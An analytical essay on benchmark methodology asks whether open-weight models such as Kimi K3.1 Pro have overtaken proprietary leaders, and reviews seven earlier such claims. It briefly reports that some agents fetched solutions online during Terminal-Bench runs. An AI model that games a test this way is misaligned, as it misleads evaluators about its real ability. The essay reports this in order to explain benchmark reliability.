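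Proprietary developers choose favourable harnesses too. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of benchmark notes, lists 82% for Claude Mythos Preview in Terminus 2 and 75.1% for GPT-5.4 in a specialised OpenAI harness, and warns that the comparison is inexact.

Models run at the same effort setting can use very different numbers of tokens. Sonnet 5.5 led Astra by 3.6 points on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, with both set to "max", but it used 13 times as many tokens (19.4 billion versus 1.5 billion) and cost more than twice as much to run ($7,300 versus $3,300).

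Limits on time and computing power can also lower a model's score. When Terminal-Bench (2026) reviewed version 2.0, it found eight tasks whose limits were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish reliably, and nine that depended on outside software that had since changed. After the team fixed these and other faults, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by about 12 points. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, counted defects in 28 of the 89 tasks and compared 19 agents before and after the repairs. The order of the agents hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order). This suggests that large differences between models are fairly safe from such defects. A lead of one or two points could still depend on them, because two models at the top can swap places without lowering the correlation much.

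Comparing scores from different versions of a test can even create a lead that never existed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* gives K3 a score of 60 on version 4.1.1 of the firm's index. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on a later version, but K3 scored only 44 on that version. Artificial Analysis had made several changes to the index, including replacing Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 4.0.

Moonshot's Terminal-Bench row fails this check because the models in it didn't all run in the same harness. They all ran at maximum effort, but the scores that match the leaderboard come from runs in two different harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. The row therefore mixes harnesses regardless of which one Moonshot used for K3.1 Pro.

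### 3. Could the model have seen the questions?

Contamination can give a model a lead that it would lose on new questions of the same kind. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. OpenAI's audit found that leading models saw some of the problems during training. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends a different one. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

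An agent with internet access can also find answers during the test. The Terminal-Bench team found that some agents on its version 2.0 leaderboard had fetched solutions online. It now scores such attempts as zero and requires a full log of every successful attempt. Since version 3.0, it has also told agents not to look up solutions. The team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. The benchmark's files contain a marker that lets developers filter them out of training data, but nobody can force developers to use it.

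Comparing scores on the old and new versions of a test gives a rough check for contamination, because a model that had memorised the old tasks should fall further than its rivals. K3 fell from 80.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to 13% on version 4.0, a larger drop than GPT-5.6 Sol's, from 85.8% to 37.3%. But Google's proprietary Gemini 3.8 Flash fell almost as steeply as K3, from 81.3% to 19.1%. Most of the fall can be explained without contamination, because the old version had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models from middling ones.

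K3.1 Pro then raised the score from 13% to 65.7% within about three months of K3's release. The tasks were public for most of that time, so the score alone can't rule out that Moonshot trained on them or on close imitations.

Moonshot's results on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a public set of difficult academic questions, show another way a lead can depend on access to answers.

| HLE test in Moonshot's table | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 | Astra |
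|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, with tools | 70.0% | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Full set, without tools | 51.1% | 59.8% | 53.6% |
| HLE-Diamond | 39.4% | 60.9% | 65.8% |

Tools add almost 19 points to K3.1 Pro's score, 8 to Opus 5.5's and fewer than 4 to Astra's. K3.1 Pro may use tools better or, if the tools include web search, it may have found pages that discuss the questions. Readers would need the logs to tell which. Either way, the row with tools doesn't support a claim that K3.1 Pro knows more or reasons better, because it trails Opus 5.5 by almost 9 points on the same questions without tools and by over 21 on HLE-Diamond.

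Contamination can also favour proprietary models. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. That access could raise its models' scores and make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

### 4. How many tests did the developer run, and which ones did people hear about?

Moonshot's table has 47 rows. Eight are internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat. Of the other 39, K3.1 Pro has the highest score outright in 12 and shares it with Astra in one. Ten of those 12 wins are among the 21 tests that Moonshot classes as agentic. K3.1 Pro wins only one of the eight coding tests, one of the eight on reasoning, knowledge and images, and neither of the two on cybersecurity.

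For four of the 12 wins, the table has no score for at least one of the three proprietary rivals. On Harvey Legal Agent, the only proprietary model it compares with K3.1 Pro is Fable 5.1. The table also omits several strong proprietary models. It ranks K3.1 Pro second on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, but KV.by reports that Muse Wonder Full scored higher, which makes K3.1 Pro third.

Five of the 12 wins are by less than one point, and the largest is by 5.4 points, on SWE Marathon. The losses are often much larger. K3.1 Pro trails the best model by 33.5 points on Program Bench, 30 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 26.4 on HLE-Diamond. Counting wins hides this difference, because a 0.2-point win counts as much as a 30-point loss.

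A simple calculation shows how many wins a weaker model should expect. It is an illustration, with round numbers in place of measured ones. Suppose that a model is 3 points worse than its rival on average, and that the difference varies from one benchmark to another with a standard deviation of 8 points, following a normal distribution. The model leads on a benchmark whenever the difference comes out above zero, which is 3/8, or 0.375, standard deviations above its mean. The probability of that is

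1 − Φ(0.375) ≈ 0.35,

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above the mean. So the weaker model still leads on about 35% of benchmarks, or 14 out of 40. If the results are independent, it has an 89% chance of leading on at least one of any five. Its developer can fill an announcement with victories and every one of them will be true.

The figures in Moonshot's table are close to those in the illustration. On the 35 non-internal tests with percentage scores for both models, K3.1 Pro scores 3.5 points lower than Opus 5.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7. It still wins 16 of the 35, or 46%, which is more than the normal distribution would predict. Five tests account for almost all of its deficit: Program Bench, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond and two cybersecurity tests. On the other 30, the two models are less than half a point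 apart on average. K3.1 Pro is therefore nearly equal to Opus 5.5 on most of what Moonshot chose to test but far behind in a few areas, and the overall ranking depends on how much weight those areas get. This helps to explain why K3.1 Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell when Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests in late October.

News reports narrow the selection further. Metro Libre listed five tests that K3.1 Pro led, two of them by less than a point. One of the five was ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, on which K3.1 Pro scored 63% and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. The article did not mention that the models could use the programming language Python for that result. Without Python, K3.1 Pro scored 39%, Opus 5.5 scored 43% and Astra scored 52%. In all of these ZeroBench scores, a puzzle counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

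Leaderboards can select results too. Epoch AI's rankings for Terminal-Bench 2.0 list only the best combination of agent and model for each model version. This is a sensible way to measure a model's best performance, but it favours models with many entries. If repeated entries vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of five will on average be 3.5 points above the model's true score, while a single entry will on average match it. Well-known proprietary models probably gain most, since more companies build software around them.

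### 5. Is the lead larger than the noise?

A model that solves a share p of n tasks has a score with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 66% on 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.7 percentage points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so the same score there has a standard error of 5.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 77%. This calculation assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar work and that the model attempts each one once.

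Repeating the tasks reduces only part of this uncertainty. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which evens out lucky and unlucky attempts, but the benchmark still has only 66 tasks. If several of them happen to suit one model, repeating them will not remove that advantage.

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard tasks, so the comparison depends on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 each try every task once and differ on 13 of the 66. If they were equally good, each of the 13 would be like a coin toss. A split at least as lopsided as 11 to 2 would then happen about 2% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 10 to 3 about 9% of the time. K3.1 Pro would therefore have to win at least 11 of the 13 to make chance an unlikely explanation. That would be a lead of at least nine tasks, or 13.6 percentage points, and none of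 the three published comparisons shows a gap close to that between these two models.

The public leaderboard gives smaller margins, such as 64.8% ± 3.1 for Opus 5.5. According to Snorkel AI, these reflect the variation between repeated runs. They indicate whether Opus would score similarly if it repeated the same 66 tasks, but not whether it would do as well on 66 others. Even with these smaller margins, its 3.9-point lead over K3.1 Pro is uncertain. If K3.1 Pro's margin is also about 3.1, the margin for the difference is about 4.4 points.

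K3.1 Pro's own scores on the same tasks differ by more than that, with 67% from Artificial Analysis and 60.9% on Snorkel AI's list. Variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so the two testers' harnesses or settings may have contributed. K3.1 Pro did come first in Artificial Analysis's test, but its lead is too small and too sensitive to the set-up to establish that it is better at this kind of work than Opus 5.5. The evidence doesn't establish that it is worse either, so a fair headline would have called them level.

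Noise matters less when a gap is large. No plausible amount of luck would explain K3.1 Pro's 25-point deficit to Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science.

### 6. Do private tests and real use agree?

Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, so a lead on a public benchmark needs confirmation from a private one. K3.1 Pro has two relevant results, and they conflict.

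AutomationBench-AA tests models on business processes that involve several pieces of software. Its test set is private, so developers can't easily train on the questions. K3.1 Pro leads in Moonshot's table with 73.3% to Opus 5.5's 69.5%. Its predecessor, K3, also came first in July, when The Decoder reported Artificial Analysis's own measurement of 53%. These results support a lead for K3.1 Pro better than any public test does, though they cover only one kind of office work.

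The other private test, AA-Briefcase, consists of long projects like those a consultant or analyst might do. It ranks models by Elo score, a rating calculated from comparisons between pairs of answers. In Moonshot's table, Opus 5.5 scores 1803 and K3.1 Pro scores 1678. On the usual Elo scale, that 125-point difference means judges would prefer Opus 5.5's work about two times in three. K3.1 Pro beats Astra, which scores 1569, by 109 points.

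Even a private test measures only what its marking scheme can detect. METR (2026) investigated this with SWE-bench Verified, whose automatic grader accepts a code change if it passes certain tests. METR asked four people who maintain three of the benchmark's twelve software projects whether they would accept changes that the grader had passed, and they would have rejected many. The three projects supply only 95 of the 500 problems, but METR found that models succeed on these about as often as on the rest, so the result probably applies to the whole benchmark. The models might still rank in the same order if maintainers marked the work, but a lead of two points in automatic passes could easily disappear.

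Automatic graders also mistakenly reject good work. In another audit of coding tests, OpenAI had five engineers review each suspicious task after AI agents had examined it. The engineers were more likely than the agents to call a task broken.

Evidence from real use does not depend on a grader. Agent Arena follows sessions in which people use a model for their own long tasks, and records whether they confirm that a task is finished, praise the result, complain or correct the model. It also counts failed commands. It uses these signals to estimate how much better or worse each model does than average. IT之家 reports that Agent Arena's November ranking used more than 17,500 sessions and placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but 13th overall.

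| Agent Arena measure, compared with the average model | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +0.9% | +5.1% |
| Reliability of commands | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Praise against complaints | +1.3% | +7.7% |

These figures suggest that K3.1 Pro became much better at command-line work in general, although its jump from 13% to 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may exaggerate the improvement. If Moonshot had only trained the model to solve the benchmark's public tasks, users' own commands would have kept failing as often as before. Instead, it went from below average to the best open-weight result on that measure.

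But Agent Arena does not support the claim that K3.1 Pro leads proprietary models. Twelve models did better overall, and K3.1 Pro was only fourth among open-weight models on the share of tasks that users confirmed as finished. The users' tasks include ordinary chat and office work as well as coding, so the ranking is not a direct check on Terminal-Bench, though it is closer to what most customers need.

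### 7. Can people download the model that took the test?

A developer can test one version of a model and release another. Moonshot, for example, made two versions of K3.1 Pro. According to KV.by, the company found that the extra training had greatly increased the model's ability to find security flaws, and it removed cybersecurity data from both stages of training for the open-weight version. On the internal test xdev-bench-hard, which uses recently discovered flaws in widely used software, the original version solved 90.5% of the problems and the open-weight version solved 81.0%, compared with 33.3% for K3.

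Moonshot listed the lower figure in its table, so at least that row describes the weights that people can download. The company may have used the same version for every row, but a match in one row doesn't prove it. Artificial Analysis published its first-place result in October, when outsiders could use K3.1 Pro only through Moonshot's service. If that service ran the version with the cybersecurity data, the 67% score belongs to a model that nobody can download. Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes security tasks, and failing two more of them would lower the score by three points. Someone with the published weights could check this by running the 66 tasks again under the same conditions.

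In practice, most testers would have to rent the model from a host. That creates the opposite problem, because a careless host makes the model look worse than it is. Hosts often compress the weights to save memory, which can reduce accuracy. They may also limit answer length, or format the model's tool requests incorrectly so that the harness can't carry them out. NxCode notes that K3's performance also depends on whether the software keeps its earlier reasoning. If the host or the harness discards that reasoning between steps, the model has to continue a long task without it.

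Testers with private questions, who often depend on outside hosts, run the greatest risk of this. They can check for the problem by running a public benchmark on both the developer's service and the outside host. This reveals large faults quickly, but small ones take many attempts to detect. With pass rates near 66%, and if every attempt counts as independent, a 3-point drop reaches two standard errors only after about 2,000 attempts on each service. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, that means 30 complete runs on each service, and each run costs thousands of dollars for many of the leading models. Testers can spend less by trying several hosts and discarding any that does clearly worse than the others, but this will miss a fault that all of them share.

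## What became of earlier claims that an open-weight model had taken the lead

Seven open-weight models released between July 2024 and July 2026 drew claims from developers or journalists that they had matched or passed the best proprietary models. Three of the claims failed when outsiders tested them. Two of the models came close to the frontier on a broad measure, and two led only on particular tests. None of the seven set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

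The September 2026 edition of Epoch AI's index has scores for six of the seven models, so each of those six can be compared with the record on its release day. The scores differ slightly from those in the May edition.

### 2024: Llama 3.1 405B and Reflection 70B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024 and called it the first frontier-level open model, competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta was claiming to have caught up, and its own results were mixed. Llama scored 96.8% to Claude's 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 51.1% to Claude's 59.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

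The ECI largely supports Meta's claim. Llama scored 128.97, slightly above the original GPT-4o's 128.80 and about one point below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had taken the record 33 days earlier. Llama's 90% confidence interval runs from 124.67 to 130.76, so it may have been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since GPT-4, no other open-weight model on Epoch's list has come so close to the record on its release day.

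Meta's model stayed that close for 51 days. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models to reason at length before answering. The record rose to 136.64, leaving Llama almost eight points behind.

A week before that, Matt Shumer, who runs the software company HyperWrite, had announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world. He had fine-tuned Meta's smaller Llama 3.1 70B to write out its reasoning, look for mistakes and correct them. He said the result beat GPT-4o on every benchmark he had tried. Artificial Analysis then tested the published weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found they scored lower than the Llama model Shumer had started from.

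Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave testers access to a private version, which did better but still fell short of his figures. He apologised within days. In October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, traced some of the inflated scores to a bug in the evaluation code. The claim collapsed quickly because anyone could download the weights and repeat the tests.

### 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K2 Thinking

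DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 and said it performed on a par with OpenAI's o1. In DeepSeek's own results, R1 led o1 by 79.8% to 79.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and by 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but trailed by about four percentage points on the hardest part of GPQA. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so R1's lead there was smaller than one problem.

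R1 scored 139.72 on the ECI, and o1 scored 142.67. Their confidence intervals just fail to overlap, so R1 was probably a little weaker overall. Still, it came within three points of a model that OpenAI had released to developers only five weeks earlier.

Much of the public took R1 for a bigger change than that. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* gives several reasons besides the model's quality. People compared the computing cost of one DeepSeek training run with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek also offered a free app that showed the model's reasoning, which users had rarely seen. And it released R1 just before a series of American models, when its position looked better than it would for months afterward. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small and relatively cheap model, came out 11 days after R1 and scored 141.49 on the ECI.

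In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published a study that compared three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed "DeepSeek trailing far behind." R1's scores do look bad. It solved 16.7% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

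But that comparison is weak evidence about the claim DeepSeek made in January. All four American models came out after R1, and GPT-5 was almost seven months newer. CAISI did not include o1, the model DeepSeek said R1 matched. The study is a fairer test of DeepSeek V3.1, which came out after GPT-5. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

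CAISI's test conditions may also have lowered R1's scores. CAISI measured 25.4% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, about half the score DeepSeek had reported. In a later report, CAISI acknowledged that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and token limits. R1 predates most of the training that teaches models to work with tools, so an unfamiliar harness could have lowered its score more than it lowered newer models' scores.

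Llama 4 Maverick's high rank on Arena in April 2025 belonged to a different model from the one people could download. Meta announced that an experimental chat version had a rating of 1417, which put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and did not publish its weights. When Arena added the version Meta released, that version ranked 32nd. Arena said that Meta had not followed the site's expectations, and the site changed its rules.

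The released Maverick scored 133.03 on the ECI, 11.6 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored almost seven points below R1, so it was not the best open-weight model.

In November 2025 Moonshot made a narrower claim for Kimi K2 Thinking. It reported that the model beat GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools (44.9% to 41.7%) and on BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts online (60.2% to 54.9%), but scored lower than GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified. News reports often said only that an open model had beaten GPT-5.

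CAISI tested K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks and found it more capable than any earlier Chinese model but behind the leading American ones.

| Benchmark (CAISI's runs) | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
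| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 83.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

K2 Thinking had the best score on one of the eight tests, SMT 2025. Its lead was 1.3 points, which is less than one problem on a 58-problem test, and it trailed GPT-5 by 7.6 points on the other mathematics test. If anything, CAISI's choice of rivals favoured K2 Thinking, because both proprietary models were at least three months older. CAISI's results contradict the headlines about a general victory over GPT-5, but they leave Moonshot's two specific claims untested because CAISI did not run the tests on which those claims were based.

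### 2026: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The company called it the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 "under similar token consumption." Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 less than three weeks earlier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the first half of this, finding that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding and probably the most capable overall. It does not support the comparison with Opus. On PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language and has to pass hidden checks, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI put GLM-5.2 significantly below even Opus 4.6, which was released in February.

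Older public tests would have put GLM-5.2 ahead of Opus 4.8. It scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, half a point higher, and 97.8% on SMT 2025, about two points higher. But every model that CAISI lists scored at least 90% on both, so the tests could no longer separate the strongest models from the rest.

Open-weight models often score lower than they should because testers run them badly, and CAISI tried to avoid this. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores. It ran a compressed version, but apparently the same one Z.ai serves to customers. For the mathematics tests it also used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

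Two objections remain. Z.ai's claim applied to similar token use, whereas CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at its maximum thinking setting. CAISI also switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so their scores may be higher than an ordinary customer would get. This matters mainly for cybersecurity, where those safeguards block many requests. It is unlikely to explain a 19-point gap in translating programs from one programming language to another.

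A month later, Kimi K3 drew the largest reaction since R1. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day, 16 July, that China appeared to be rapidly erasing America's lead. Fortune (2026) made its conclusion conditional on K3's results holding up, and added that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Claude Fable 5 until early 2027.

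Moonshot AI itself claimed less. It said in its announcement that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it listed a noticeable gap in user experience among K3's limitations. Counterpoint Research (2026) also pointed out that K3 was not yet an open-weight model, because Moonshot had not published the weights, which it planned to do by 27 July.

K3 could look like a leader in Moonshot's table of 35 tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted 19 tests on which K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5. But K3 beat every other model in the table on only seven tests, and never by more than two points.

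Some of K3's leads came from outside testers. It ranked first for website coding on Arena, with a rating of 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual rating scale, that 48-point lead means users would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. K3 also came first by a wide margin on a legal test that counts the tasks on which a model meets every criterion. But when scored by the share of individual criteria met, K3 led by only 94.6% to 93.6%, according to thezvi.

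These were real leads on single tests, but it was a mistake to generalise from them. thezvi traces Axios' claim about America's lead to an Arena result alone. On broader measures, K3 was close behind the leaders. It came third on the Artificial Analysis index at the time with 57 points, and scored 157.33 on the ECI, about five points below Fable 5. thezvi thought K3 was at least four months behind, and more likely six.

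UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, but only on cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and much worse than the best American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack (average) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
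| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 (average) |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released proprietary models had also completed it, and the two most reliable did so six and seven times out of ten.

The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of the way K3 was hosted, and they based its overall cyber rating on one benchmark of 41 tasks. They also stopped each network attack at 100 million tokens. K3 uses tokens heavily, so a higher limit might have let it get further. As with GLM-5.2, the American models ran without their outer safeguards. With those safeguards on, a stronger proprietary model might help a customer less than K3 would, since K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

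Even so, K3 was probably behind the leaders in cybersecurity, since on the 41 browser tasks it never reached a level that they reached about half the time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* tested a copy that the security company ran itself, which avoided the hosting problem. It found K3 strong on self-contained technical tasks, which fits AISI's earlier finding that open-weight models are closer to the frontier on short cyber tasks than on long attacks. Mathematics was another weak area, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

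### The seven cases compared

The ECI column gives the distance between each model and the record on its release day.

| Model | Claim | What outside tests found | ECI gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Meta: competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Level with GPT-4o, just below Claude | 1.0 | Near-parity |
| Reflection 70B, September 2024 | Shumer: beats GPT-4o on every test tried | Published weights worse than the model it was built from | – | False |
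| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek: on a par with o1 | Slightly below o1 | 3.0 | Near-parity |
| Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | Meta: second place on Arena | Released version ranked 32nd | 11.6 | False for the released model |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | Moonshot: ahead of GPT-5 on two tests | First on one of CAISI's eight tests; Moonshot's two not checked | 4.2 | Single-test lead |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Z.ai: between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding | Below Opus 4.6 on a private coding test | 10.5 | Coding comparison not borne out |
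| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Axios: America's lead is disappearing | First in website coding, third overall | 5.2 | Single-test leads |

The cutoff for near-parity is a matter of judgement. The table uses three points, which is about two and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. A cutoff of six points would also include K2 Thinking and K3, bringing the total to four of the seven. No reasonable cutoff would include Maverick or GLM-5.2.

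Developers were often more careful in their claims than the people who wrote about them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and, in 2024, Meta claimed that their models matched or beat proprietary models on named tests, and Moonshot said outright that two proprietary models were better than K3. Reading the developer's announcement is often enough to correct a claim that an open-weight model has taken the lead.

### The record on broad measures

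Seven famous cases could give a misleading picture, because an open-weight model might have taken the lead without much publicity. But on Epoch's list, which covers well over a hundred models, all 17 that set a new overall record between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and 1 September 2026 were proprietary. OpenAI made 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. (When a company released two models on the same day, the count includes only the better one.)

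Some of these records lasted long enough to give followers a chance to catch up. GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 for a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Most leads were much shorter, with a median of about seven weeks since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

The list also contains a near miss that attracted far less attention than R1. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released the weights of a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, which scored 144.77, 2.7 points behind the record of 147.51 then held by OpenAI's o3-pro. R1 had been slightly further behind. Thezvi's list of the ten releases between R1 and K3 most likely to have set off another panic doesn't include this Qwen3 model. GPT-5 came out 13 days after it and widened the gap to more than five points.

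| Open-weight model | Points below the record at release | Days since the latest record | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.0 | 33 | 51 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.7 | 45 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 34 | 70 |

All three open-weight models were released at least a month after the latest proprietary record. They stayed close to the leading proprietary models for two to ten weeks.

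An open-weight model could have briefly taken the lead without Epoch's list showing it, because the scores are estimates. Llama 3.1 405B scored close enough to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that their true order could have been the reverse. A reversal is much less likely for the later models. When K3 came out, for example, the top of its confidence interval was 159.70, almost three points below Fable 5's score.

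The list stops at the beginning of September, but Raschka's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which run to early December, show no crossover either.

Arena, which rates models by user preference, provides a second long record, and open-weight models have come closer to leading there. The investor Tunguz (2026) charted the best open-weight and proprietary ratings from 2023 to July 2026 and found that proprietary models had an enormous lead in 2023. After R1's release, the two sides were almost level for nearly a year, until the proprietary models GPT-5.2 and later Fable 5 pulled ahead. He concludes that open models "have never taken an open-water lead," which doesn't rule out a brief, narrow one.

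In Stanford HAI's figures, open-weight models came closest to the best proprietary models earlier, in 2024. The two accounts may differ because a difference of a few rating points can be counted as either a tie or a gap. Both show proprietary models clearly ahead again in 2026.

In late November 2026, proprietary models held the top ten places in Arena's general ranking, even though K3 had led the website-coding category four months earlier.

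## Why followers catch up, and what passing the leader would take

Most open-weight developers have far less computing power, or compute, than the proprietary leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the open-weight developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open-weight models still reach the leaders' scores within months. The essay, by Epoch's Anson Ho, considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the compute might compete at the frontier: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only invention can put a developer ahead, though copying can bring it close enough to make passing the leaders easier later.

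For each of these, Ho asks whether it helps the smaller developer more than the leader. If a new method halves training costs for both, a leader with ten times as much compute keeps that advantage.

### How methods spread

Developers learn each other's methods from papers, from researchers who change jobs and from studying finished products. Even knowing that something works helps them decide where to put their effort. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Academics who knew only the outline of its design built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored 80.3% on one accuracy measure, fairly close to AlphaFold 2's 90.2%.

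Followers caught up even faster on reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview on some measures about four months after o1-preview's release. Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, and guesses that the full o1 took ten times as many.

Copying still takes time and money. A developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need another three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just look up what works. The leaders copy too, and they recruit researchers from smaller laboratories. Ho has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1 was announced.

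A small developer may also gain less from the same method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶. These are tiny amounts of training by current standards, so the result may not hold for large models. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concludes that some advances help only at large scale, which favours whoever has the most compute.

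### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Better methods and better training data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate with the formula

C = k ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family by the same recipe. They then calculated b for other models and measured how quickly it rose at the frontier. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

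That figure is very uncertain because estimates of k differ across the three model families. The fall is 4-fold using Llama 2 alone and 20-fold using Llama 3.1 alone.

A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, tracks over time the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of several levels on the Artificial Analysis index. For the median level, that amount fell by a factor of 16 per year. An average weighted towards the levels with the best data gives a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

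| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, models at the capability frontier | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best methods and data | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, median level | 16-fold | – |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | – |
| Scher's overall judgement | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's personal best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

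Scher's method is sensitive to unusual models. Its results for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The highest comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less, a difference too large to come from a week of improvements in training. A reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B caused the high figures because both relied on very large amounts of compute. When Scher removed them, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, so the median is the safer estimate. It may still be too high, because developers increasingly train for the tests in the index, and because reasoning models need less compute for training but more when they answer.

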